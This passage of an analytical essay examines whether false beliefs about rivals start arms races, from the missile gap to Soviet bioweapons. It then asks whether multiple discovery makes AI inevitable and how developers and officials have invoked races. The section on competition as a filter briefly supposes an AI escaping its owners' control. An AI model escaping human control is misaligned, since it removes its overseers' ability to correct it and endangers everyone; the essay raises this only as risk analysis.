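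This case also comes closer than the German bomb to a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the feared Soviet build-up did eventually happen. The Soviets had 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, according to another estimate published by the Office of the Historian. By about 1970 they had more than the United States. McNamara thought that each side's programme drove the other's. He warned that a heavy American missile defence would make the Soviets build more missiles to overwhelm it. He called this effect the "action-reaction phenomenon" in a speech reproduced in the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*.

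The American build-up probably made the Soviet one larger and faster without being the only reason for it. The Soviets had begun work on their second ICBM before the large American build-up, and they kept adding missiles after the United States stopped at 1,054 in 1967. If they had only been responding to the Americans, they would have levelled off too. Belfield's estimate that the missile gap brought the stockpiling of ICBMs forward by about five years is plausible, but it depends on what the Soviets would have done if the Americans had held back.

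### The biological programme that America had closed

In Belfield's shorter example, the Soviet Union was mistaken about the United States. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. Over the next three years the government destroyed its stockpiles, with the press watching, and converted the laboratories. In 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union had meanwhile approved an expansion of its own programme, which grew to 40 or 50 facilities and violated the treaty for at least its first 17 years. Belfield says the Soviets did this at least partly because they assumed the Americans would cheat.

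Two historians who co-wrote the standard account of the programme give this idea different weight. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, calls distrust of Nixon's announcement an important factor. The KGB told weapons scientists that the United States was still doing offensive research, and military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help generals win funding. But Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known the truth.

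The Americans gave the Soviets a reason to doubt Nixon's announcement. After it, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret American programme still existed, and kept up the deception until mid-1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, concludes from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception made no difference to the decision, even though the case looks like a false belief starting a race. Soviet Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception. Papers from 1971 would be better evidence, but historians don't have them.

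Both historians describe motives that had little to do with American cheating. The Soviet programme dated from 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one. In about 1970 its chief promoter was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who wanted Soviet biology to catch up with Western genetics. He reportedly said the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon. His military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to defend it from colleagues who thought it useless. An American threat gave both men a useful argument for the programme, whether or not they believed in it.

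Better evidence did not change Soviet policy. Moscow had already made its decision by August 1972, when a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons laboratories, and the delegation's leader complained that the visit was superficial. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the programme, without success.

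The United States had ended its biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviets to do the same. It already had nuclear weapons, and Zilinskas says it closed the programme because biological weapons were not militarily useful. If a weapon is worth little to its owner, giving it up can be the best choice whatever a rival does.

### When the rival really was racing

The Soviet atomic bomb was largely a response to the American one. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He correctly inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and told Stalin. A small Soviet project began in 1943, and Stalin turned it into a crash programme in August 1945, after Hiroshima. The Soviets tested their first bomb four years later, with much help from spies. American officials had expected them to take much longer,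 the opposite of the missile gap mistake, which overestimated Soviet progress.

The fear of a German bomb program that hardly existed led to an American bomb, which led to a Soviet one. A false belief therefore helped cause a real race, though with a different rival from the one Szilárd had feared. Stalin would probably have wanted the bomb eventually anyway. But after Hiroshima he was responding to a weapon that existed, so correcting his beliefs would not have removed it.

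After the Soviet test, the United States had to decide whether to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading scientists opposed it, but President Truman overruled them in January 1950. Soviet physicists were already working on one too. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. If Sakharov was right, Stalin would have pursued the hydrogen bomb whatever the United States did, but Truman didn't try holding back to find out.

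Britain and Germany had different reasons for building warships in their naval race before the First World War. Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to create a fleet strong enough to deter Britain from fighting it. It wanted prestige and influence, and was not copying a British expansion. Britain, which depended on its navy, built mostly to stay ahead. After Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, both countries had to build the new, more expensive type.

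Belfield mentions the dreadnoughts as a possible case of correct intelligence about a rival, but even here a false alarm sped up the race. In 1909 the British Admiralty warned that Germany might have 17 of the new ships by the spring of 1912, so Britain ordered eight in 1909 instead of four. Germany had only nine by the spring of 1912. Winston Churchill, who had argued for the smaller order, later wrote that there had been no secret German dreadnoughts. From 1912 Germany gave priority to its army, and the naval race eased even though the two governments had failed to reach an agreement.

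### Starting a race and keeping it going

A false belief mattered most before a government had spent much money. Once a programme existed, it gained other supporters, such as scientists who wanted to finish their work and officials whose careers depended on it. Belfield uses this to explain why the Soviet and American biological programmes diverged. The Soviet programme sustained a large group of people with a stake in its growth, and they influenced how the government saw the American threat. Nixon's decision left no such group in the United States.

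In each of these cases, some of the people involved didn't learn the truth when others did. Rotblat had to keep quiet about his reasons, the American government classified its evidence on Soviet missiles, and the KGB went on telling Soviet scientists that America was cheating. In theory, a public correction could have more effect than a private one. These cases don't test that, so they don't show that correcting a false belief is useless once a race has begun.

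These cases also can't show how often false beliefs start races. Belfield picked his main examples because the races were mistaken, and when readers objected, he agreed that critics could fault him for selecting cases by their outcome. He said he was offering a cautionary tale and had not tried to find out whether governments more often race by mistake or fail to race by mistake. Governments can also underestimate a rival. For example, the Soviet atomic bomb came years earlier than American officials expected.

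Races that never started are much harder to find than those that did. A government that suspects a rival, investigates and does nothing may leave only a memo in a closed archive, and one that never becomes suspicious leaves no record at all. Historians therefore see the false alarms that led to weapons far more often than those that did not, which makes false alarms seem more likely to start a race than they are. Historians also miss cases where two governments trusted each other and neither began to build, which would be the best evidence that expectations can prevent a race.

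## The record of invention: does multiple discovery show that AI is inevitable?

A determinist can accept that the United States built the atomic bomb out of a mistaken fear of Germany, and still think that once physicists knew how to split uranium, somebody would soon have built one anyway. On this view, beliefs about rivals only affect who builds it first. The main evidence for this view is that two or more people have often invented the same thing independently at about the same time.

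### The case that the future is fixed

A bold recent version of the argument comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. They think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, because physics limits what is possible and economic incentives determine which of the possible technologies people develop.

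Many of their examples are simultaneous discoveries. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray took almost identical telephone designs to the patent office on the same day in 1876. Societies that had no contact also developed similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs after more than 10,000 years of separate development, both had irrigated farms, street grids, currency and bureaucracies that collected taxes.

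Barnett and colleagues infer that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. They estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4 became available in about 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

They also consider technologies that societies have turned down. Nuclear power was easy to give up, they say, because coal and gas do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them. Britain once banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad, and American controls on encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Human cloning looks like a real exception, but it would take decades to give anyone an advantage, and it has been feasible for only about a generation. They therefore end up defending a narrower claim than the picture of the stream suggests, which is that societies cannot forgo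 a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages.

They expect such advantages from AI that replaces workers entirely, so they think the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. An engineer with doubts about the work will find it easier to apply after reading that refusing would make no difference. The company's interest is a good reason to check the history, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

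Much of the argument is that people will build whatever rewards them most, which could be true even if no two people had ever independently invented the same thing. The strictly determinist part of the argument rests on simultaneous discovery, which researchers have studied for a century.

### Counting multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list of inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. It has 148 entries, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a summary of their paper. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) says that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway, and asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

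Robert Merton, who described the self-fulfilling prophecy, is also the determinists' favourite authority on multiple discovery. He argued in 1961 that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that discoveries made only once, which he called singletons, are the exceptions that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unpublished, and other scientists rediscovered them. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton also argued that scientists worry so much about being first that many singletons would probably have been multiples if a quicker rival had not cut the other scientists' work short.

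The law professor Mark Lemley extended the idea to patents. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, he says that almost every one of the hundreds of important technologies researchers have surveyed was invented independently by two or more teams. When an invention has only one inventor, he thinks the reason is often an accident or an experimental error.

Critics first object that the discoveries counted as multiples may not be the same discovery. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) complains that Lemley's simultaneous inventors didn't have the same invention. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) repeats an old doubt about whether the scientists who share the credit for the conservation of energy had really discovered the same thing. A broad enough label will always cover many inventors. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history that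 lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. Either the light bulb was very likely to be invented, or the term covers many different lamps, most of which weren't much use.

People also have a financial reason to claim a shared invention. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), Western Union owned the rights to Gray's telephone and fought Bell's company over them until 1879, which cost millions of dollars.

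Some of the inventors also knew about each other. John Howells and Ron Katznelson, writing for IPWatchdog (2011), accused Lemley of failing to check that his cases were inventions, or that they were simultaneous. Lemley (2011), in *Lemley Responds*, stood by his history and described inventors as "both building on and racing against each other". That may be enough for his argument about patent law, but it is a problem for a determinist. If two inventors hurried because each had heard about the other, their near tie is partly a result of the race, and it doesn't show that both would have succeeded at that time without a rival.

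### How often does it happen?

A more basic problem with the lists is that their compilers went looking for multiples. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show only that multiple discovery is possible. To find out how common it is, researchers have to start from all discoveries, and the rates they get are low. In a survey of 1,947 scientists in 1966, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5% of projects were eventually scooped. In structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein structure they solve, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Disputes between American patent applicants over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of successful applications.

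Michaël Bikard also looked for multiple discoveries, by searching for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same brackets. He collected 10,927 pairs, many of them printed back to back in the same journal. His method works only for papers that others cite, so it can't give a reliable rate of multiple discovery for science as a whole.

Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea. If someone else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will within 20 years. Most dropped ideas would therefore go unpublished for decades. These figures probably understate how often ideas are rediscovered, because people who hear that they have been beaten stop work and aren't counted.

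A determinist can reply that the average idea matters little, and Clancy largely agrees. Important problems attract more people, and the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If an important idea had a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year (Clancy's illustrative figure), the chance that nobody found it in 20 years would be only 12%. He concludes that the main trunk of science and technology is robust, but the position of its branches and twigs is not.

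Advanced AI is now about as prominent as any technological goal has ever been, so it belongs to the trunk. But Clancy's reasoning applies to ideas whose importance people can see beforehand. Few people work on ideas that look important only in hindsight, so if one of them gives up, the invention may be delayed for a long time. AI has many backup inventors today because so many people believe it will be valuable. That belief is about payoffs, not inevitability, but it means the number of teams depends on what people expect.

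### What chance can explain

Multiples can be common even when discovery is far from certain. Suppose that many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a certain discovery, and that the expected number who succeed is one. The number of discoverers then follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution:

| Number of discoverers | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
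| Two or more | 26% |

More than a third of the possible discoveries never happened, but a historian sees only those that did. Because 42% of those are multiples, the record looks like strong evidence of inevitability.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton studied models of this kind and spent a decade collecting 1,434 multiples to compare with them. He also simulated versions with different assumptions, such as whether researchers hear of each other's successes and failures. The versions produced similar frequencies of discoveries with two, three or more discoverers, but different numbers of discoveries that nobody makes. So we couldn't work out how many feasible inventions nobody has made, even from a perfect count of multiples.

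Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the Poisson model on a much larger scale. They took 12,564 highly cited papers from a database of over 40 million journal articles. Each had displaced an earlier paper, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new one and ignore the old. They treated papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiple discoveries. Large clusters of these discoveries were far more common than the model predicts, as they were in Merton's list, Simonton's list and a set of protein structures. They conclude that multiple discoveries aren't independent of each other. They still regard breakthroughs as inevitable under the right conditions, and say that funding and infrastructure shape how and when they happen.

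Their matching is also loose, since two papers can displace the same predecessor with different ideas. One of their main examples is the double helix, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) warns that their measure can also hide a simultaneous discovery completely if one of the papers cites the other.

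### Five teams

Merton himself acknowledged in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that a discovery is inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. We know who succeeded, but usually not how many others tried and failed. He warned that if the number of people working on a problem keeps falling, its solution may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He was advising research funders, some of whom wanted to save money by paying only one team to work on each problem.

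Suppose five teams are trying to build something, and each has an independent 50% chance of succeeding within three years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. If one team quits, the chance is still 94%, so that team would be nearly right to say that its decision changed nothing.

Now suppose all five teams stay but lose most of their interest, perhaps because an accident frightened them or investors no longer expect a profit. If each team's chance falls to 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

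Multiple discovery is good evidence about what happens when one team quits. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium from Héroult. But both men wanted to make cheap aluminium, so their case doesn't show what would have happened if chemists had lost interest in it. Each of the five teams can correctly believe that the technology will arrive even if that team quits, but if all five quit, the chance of it arriving is zero.

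Interest that rises and falls together also produces the large clusters that Li and colleagues found. Say the five teams are equally likely to be in the keen state or the half-hearted one, so that each has a 30% chance on average. Compare them with five teams whose chances of 30% are independent:

| | Independent interest | Shared interest |
|---|---|---|
| At least one team succeeds | 83% | 69% |
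| All five succeed | 0.2% | 1.6% |

With shared interest, all five succeed more than six times as often, and all five fail nearly twice as often. Simultaneous discoveries may therefore be a sign of fashion, which can end. The clusters could also arise because some discoveries are easier or more valuable than others.

The leading AI companies are not independent. Borretti observes that the same small set of researchers keeps moving between them, and that the companies all adopted the same methods at about the same time, from training on ever more text to the current focus on reinforcement learning (improving a model by rewarding successful attempts). A shock that discouraged one company would probably discourage the others. But the shared staff and methods also make it easier for the rest to replace a company that quits, which strengthens the determinists' case against quitting alone.

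It also matters who quits. Merton thought that a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries. If only a few hundred people can push AI forward, many of them refusing could delay the field far out of proportion to their number.

### Whether, when and in what form

The 41% chance covers only three years. If the five half-hearted teams carry on at the same rate, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 96% after 18 years. The loss of interest would then have delayed the technology by about 15 years but done little to prevent it. In reality the rate would change. Cheaper computing would raise it, and an enforced government ban would lower it.

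Inventions don't always follow quickly on their prerequisites. (Roughly) Daily quotes the writer Brian Potter on the maser, the forerunner of the laser. Its scientific and technical ingredients had existed for decades before Charles Townes thought of combining them, and Potter suspects that such waits are common. Mechanize puts the wait for GPT-4 at only two years, but it counts from when enough computing power became available. Companies invest in making more chips when they expect demand for them, so lower expectations could delay the prerequisites as well as the invention.

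In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, says that individual choices brought general AI decades closer. He notes that OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return, and that Google published the design behind modern language models although keeping it secret would have been more profitable. He also points out that experts have greatly shortened their forecasts since 2020. The shorter forecasts show that progress surprised the experts, but not that these decisions caused it. Other companies might have done something similar a few years later.

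Choice affects what form a technology takes more than whether it is invented. Clancy describes two cases in which politics separated groups of scientists. After the First World War broke out, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists on the two sides worked on increasingly different topics. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different fields. One American, Persi Diaconis, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Mathematics is the same everywhere, so if knowledge could develop in only one order, the two groups should have developed the same fields. On the other hand, American mathematicians didn't become dramatically more productive once they could read the Soviet work, which suggests that they hadn't missed much that was fundamental.

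Barnett and colleagues set out to dismiss the choice between building AI that replaces workers and building AI that assists them. That choice is about the form AI takes, so the examples of the telephone and the jet engine have little bearing on it. Their case depends almost entirely on their economic argument that full replacement will be more competitive in the long run. Safety also depends partly on the form AI takes. Two countries could both build "advanced AI" while only one of them could control it.

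### Competition as a filter

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism, which he called military–economic adaptationism, that explains why determinists and their critics can both find good examples. Societies choose different technologies for many reasons. Those that choose powerful ones grow richer or stronger, and conquer their neighbours, outsell them or frighten them into copying. Over time the powerful technologies spread, including ones that most people would rather have done without. Technological change therefore looks inevitable to a historian studying whole continents over centuries, even though a closer look shows people making decisions that could have gone another way.

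This argument is better than the list of multiples because it identifies a cause, which lets us predict when determinism should fail. The filter works only when several groups compete, can't agree to stop, and suffer if they fall behind. One of Drago's own objections to Mechanize fits this argument well. He points out that states and bureaucracies never arose in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas, and says those societies lacked the kind of competition that produces states.

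Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* supports the mechanism in modern times. They argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that stronger competition between states makes leaders more willing to pursue policies that speed up adoption. Most of the technology they study came from abroad, so their work is about how inventions spread, not whether they get made.

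It also shows that the filter can operate before anyone loses. Leaders adopt a technology because they expect to suffer without it, and they can be wrong, as the Americans were about Soviet missiles. When competition works through fear of the future, mistaken expectations can drive technology just as well as correct ones. Dafoe's mechanism is therefore compatible with a self-fulfilling prophecy but doesn't require one.

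Advanced AI might not fit this competitive filter. Competition rewards technologies that make their owners stronger, and an AI that escaped control would not strengthen its owners. Careful groups normally take over what reckless groups lose, but they could not do so after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Competition also selects only between groups that behave differently. If all groups paced their AI development, none would gain on the others, so there would be no selection among them until one broke ranks.

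The number of competitors therefore matters. Borretti argues that only the United States and China are in the AI race, whereas Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons. None of them got any. So nuclear weapons, Mechanize's strongest example, show that somebody will build a decisive weapon, but not that everyone who wants one will. That is little comfort if a single builder is enough to cause a catastrophe, but it suggests that governments can limit a technology even when it has no substitute.

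### Only delay

Drago calls Mechanize's position "technocalvinism", after the doctrine that God decides who is saved before anyone is born. His best objection is that no evidence could count against it. Its defenders can say that any technology a society adopts must have offered a decisive advantage, and that any technology nobody develops can't have mattered enough. Mechanize's treatment of cloning is open to this objection, since any technology that people have refused so far may just need more time. Barnett and colleagues could answer it by naming in advance the technologies they consider decisive and the dates by which they expect them.

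Drago's other examples are less damaging to Mechanize's argument. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts, which shows that a society can overlook a useful invention for a long time, but not that it can keep overlooking it once its neighbours have it. Governments subsidised renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels, but Mechanize already accepts that people can choose between close substitutes. Drago wants to repeat that success with AI that helps people do their jobs. Workshop Labs is working on such AI, so he too would profit if readers believed him.

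He also asks why anyone would recruit for a cause that is bound to win. Mechanize's founders say they want to hasten the outcome, which would be a reason to recruit. But if hiring good engineers brings full automation sooner, then good engineers can delay it by refusing to join, and the founders can't consistently deny this.

They don't quite deny it. They argue that barriers "will only delay the inevitable", and that delay would be a mistake because automation could bring enormous wealth and medical cures that would save people alive today. Borretti doubts that people would get these benefits, because he expects superintelligent machines to run an economy in which humans have no part. He therefore thinks the incentive that supposedly makes AI inevitable is partly an illusion. An illusion can still motivate investors, but they might change their minds if they stopped believing in it.

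In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller, a more sympathetic critic, accepts most of the determinism but rejects the conclusion. Keller responds to the stream metaphor by noting that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Keller also thinks that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is inevitable. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died when India became independent. Keller admits that slowing AI down would cost lives too, and asks the founders of Mechanize to argue openly that speed is worth the risk instead of presenting themselves as helpless.

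Pacing only delays AI. The value of an extra 15 years would depend on how well safety researchers used them. Whether the delay is worth the cures it postpones depends on how dangerous AI is and how fast safety research can go, and the history of the telephone is not evidence about either.

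## Statements by developers and officials, and the decisions they justified

The founders of Mechanize defend inevitability as a theory of history. Executives and officials more often mention it in passing to explain a decision. We know when they made those remarks and to whom, so we can check whether the decision came first and whom the speaker was trying to persuade.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

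On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". OpenAI launched that December. The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from the court record.

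Altman's first premise doesn't support his conclusion without the second, because someone who thought AI unstoppable but trusted Google would have had no reason to start a rival. The argument also works only if the newcomer lowers the overall risk, which is harder than being safer than Google. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google alone would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a more careful newcomer 6%. If the two are equally likely to finish first, the newcomer's entry lowers the overall risk to 8%. But each now has a reason to hurry, and if hurrying adds more than two percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk rises above the original 10%, even though the newcomer is more careful and was right that Google would have gone ahead anyway.

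*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message that Altman sent on the day OpenAI launched. He had heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and he wanted to raise salaries. The next day OpenAI gave each member of the founding team another $100,000 a year, on top of the $175,000 it had first offered. In February 2016 Musk told Greg Brockman, another founder, to raise pay further, because otherwise they would "get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

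That same month Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of building what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He wanted OpenAI to have a "high sense of urgency" because it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". McNamara similarly defended assuming the worst about the Soviet Union. This policy makes sense if falling behind is the only mistake to fear, but anyone who follows it will believe in races that don't exist.

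The founders held the belief and acted on it, and their rival apparently responded before they had announced the company. But the emails come from only one side, and Altman was passing on a rumour. The emails can't show whether DeepMind's leaders became more convinced that they were in a race or only wanted to keep good scientists from joining a competitor. The bidding for a few dozen researchers was also on a much smaller scale than today's race to build the most capable models.

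In its public announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that nobody could easily predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. The announcement did not mention Google or claim that AI was impossible to stop. At the trial in 2026, Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "There was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Altman testified that one reason for starting OpenAI was that no one person should control AGI, as The American Bazaar reported. The two men were by then opponents in court, but both accounts fit the emails of 2015 more closely than the announcement did. The founders seem to have worried more about who would control AI than about whether anyone could stop it.

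### Anthropic's case for joining in

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In its 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said it might prefer AI progress to slow down so that the transition took centuries instead of years or decades, but that it had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for".

Anthropic was preparing for fast AI progress by building advanced models, which is one of the things that makes progress fast. The advice to prepare fits earthquakes better, because preparing for them doesn't affect when they come. The company conceded that its whole picture might be wrong, and that its view might be "biased by our work on AI development". The document came two years after the decision it defends, so it can't show what the founders were thinking when they left OpenAI.

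According to a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later described Claude 3 Opus and its successors as advancing the frontier, and the critic says it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. If this is accurate, Anthropic used the same belief about rivals to justify first following the leaders closely and then overtaking them.

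Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in the spring of 2023 and began warning about the technology. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. He was probably right, for the same reasons that one team's withdrawal has mattered so little in the history of invention. But he was looking back on decades of research that he had done for other reasons, mostly long before the race began. His remark shows how comforting the belief can be, but it isn't evidence that the belief caused his work.

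In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He used this claim to argue that democracies should instead deny authoritarian countries advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and use the resulting lead of a few years to build AI more carefully. He thought that industry standards and a common legal framework could handle the race between companies inside the democracies, so his inevitability claim is mainly about governments like China's.

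In the same essay, Amodei calls the belief that AI will inevitably doom humanity "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He therefore accepts that a prediction about AI can help bring about what it predicts. But he treats his own prediction, that nobody can stop the technology, as a fact that follows from the simple recipe for building AI and the large rewards for doing so.

A month later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, giving the behaviour of other developers as its main reason. No other developer has tied the belief so closely to a decision. Anthropic gave the reason when it made the change, and it was going back on a written promise. But the belief can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic already expected progress to continue in early 2023 and still made the promise later that year. Perhaps it had hoped that rivals would make the same promise, and they hadn't. Or perhaps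 a pause had become more likely, because its models were closer to being dangerous, and more expensive, because it had far more revenue to lose.

Some of the rivals it had in mind were American. If Amodei is right that law could restrain those companies, their behaviour in February 2026 was a stronger reason to press for such a law than to conclude that restraint could never work.

### Governments and their rivals

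In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this recommendation as a sign that Americans now believe a race is already under way. It also quotes President Trump, who said in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else.

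Trump had already used the race to justify a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev point out in *The Stories We Govern By* that the order said the country must "act decisively to retain global leadership", which makes regulation look like a handicap.

Altman said in 2015 that nobody could stop AI, whereas these officials say that a rival is trying to win. The Commission recommended that Congress start a programme to race to AGI, which suggests that the American government had not yet entered such a race. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the situation resembles the Manhattan Project in a way the Commission did not intend, because that project also began as a race against a rival that was barely competing.

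Fear of a foreign rival doesn't always lead to a race, or even to a working technology. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to advance AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says the programme was partly motivated by anxiety about Japanese dominance and failed even by its own standards. The belief that someone was about to build powerful AI helped get the programme funded, but the computers of the time weren't good enough for it to succeed.

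### Studies of race talk

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh gave an early warning about this kind of language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of an actual race, and urged researchers to describe AI development in ways that encourage cooperation. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that claims of a race between the United States and China went beyond the evidence. Both papers discuss what such talk could do but don't try to measure how many decisions it changed.

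Oldenburg and Papyshev analyzed one text from each of three camps using the same questions, including how much room the text left for human choice. The texts came from MIRI, a research institute that expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity; Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants to speed up technology; and DAIR, a research group concerned with the harm AI already does. They concluded that each text presents the future of AI as fixed unless people adopt the remedy that text proposes.

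This stretches the idea of inevitability too far, because a forecast that something will happen unless people act is a warning. MIRI calls for an international halt, which would be pointless if it thought nobody could stop AI, and DAIR insists that people may refuse to build a technology at all. None of the three texts comes from a frontier developer, either. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

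They also describe an earlier study more directly relevant to the race. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) compared government documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. A self-fulfilling race needs rivals who share the belief, and two of them, China and the United States, stated it in these documents. But a government that calls AI inevitable may mean only that offices and factories will use it, which doesn't commit anyone to racing towards superintelligence.

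AI Now says that discussion of AGI gives AI a "veneer of inevitability", by suggesting that if one company doesn't build it another will, and that this gives governments an excuse not to regulate the systems people already use. It adds that the Biden and Trump administrations worked actively to help American companies win. There is no contradiction between these policies, since an official who believes in the race has reason both to refuse to slow the industry down and to pay to speed it up.

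In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the literary scholar James O'Sullivan proposes another mechanism, which he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". Investors put money into AGI because it seems near, researchers join the companies because the future seems to be there, and governments hold off regulating for fear of handicapping their own champions. Other kinds of AI research then lack money and people, and the prediction comes true "not because the prediction was accurate, but because it commanded resources". This loop could run with only one company, because it depends on attracting capital and talent, not on fear of a rival.

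O'Sullivan's own history, however, weakens his argument. He points out that since the middle of the last century, people have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. For most of that time, the promise attracted far less investment than it does today. The money came once the systems began to do useful things, so the prophecy probably needed some results before it could attract this much investment. His mechanism may explain how success in one approach drew resources away from the others better than it explains why the boom began.

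### Honest reasoning, excuse, sales pitch or lobbying

A chief executive who says that his company would achieve nothing by slowing down alone may have reached that view honestly. He may also have found a respectable reason for what he wanted to do anyway, or be trying to raise money or persuade legislators that rules are pointless. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same statement.

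Private messages are the best evidence of sincerity, and Altman's email looks sincere because he wrote it before there was a company to defend. But it was also a pitch for an alternative to Google, sent to a very rich man who distrusted Google. Musk's messages of early 2016 are more convincing because he was writing to people he funded and had nothing to gain by inventing his anxiety about DeepMind. He also acted on that anxiety by authorising higher pay.

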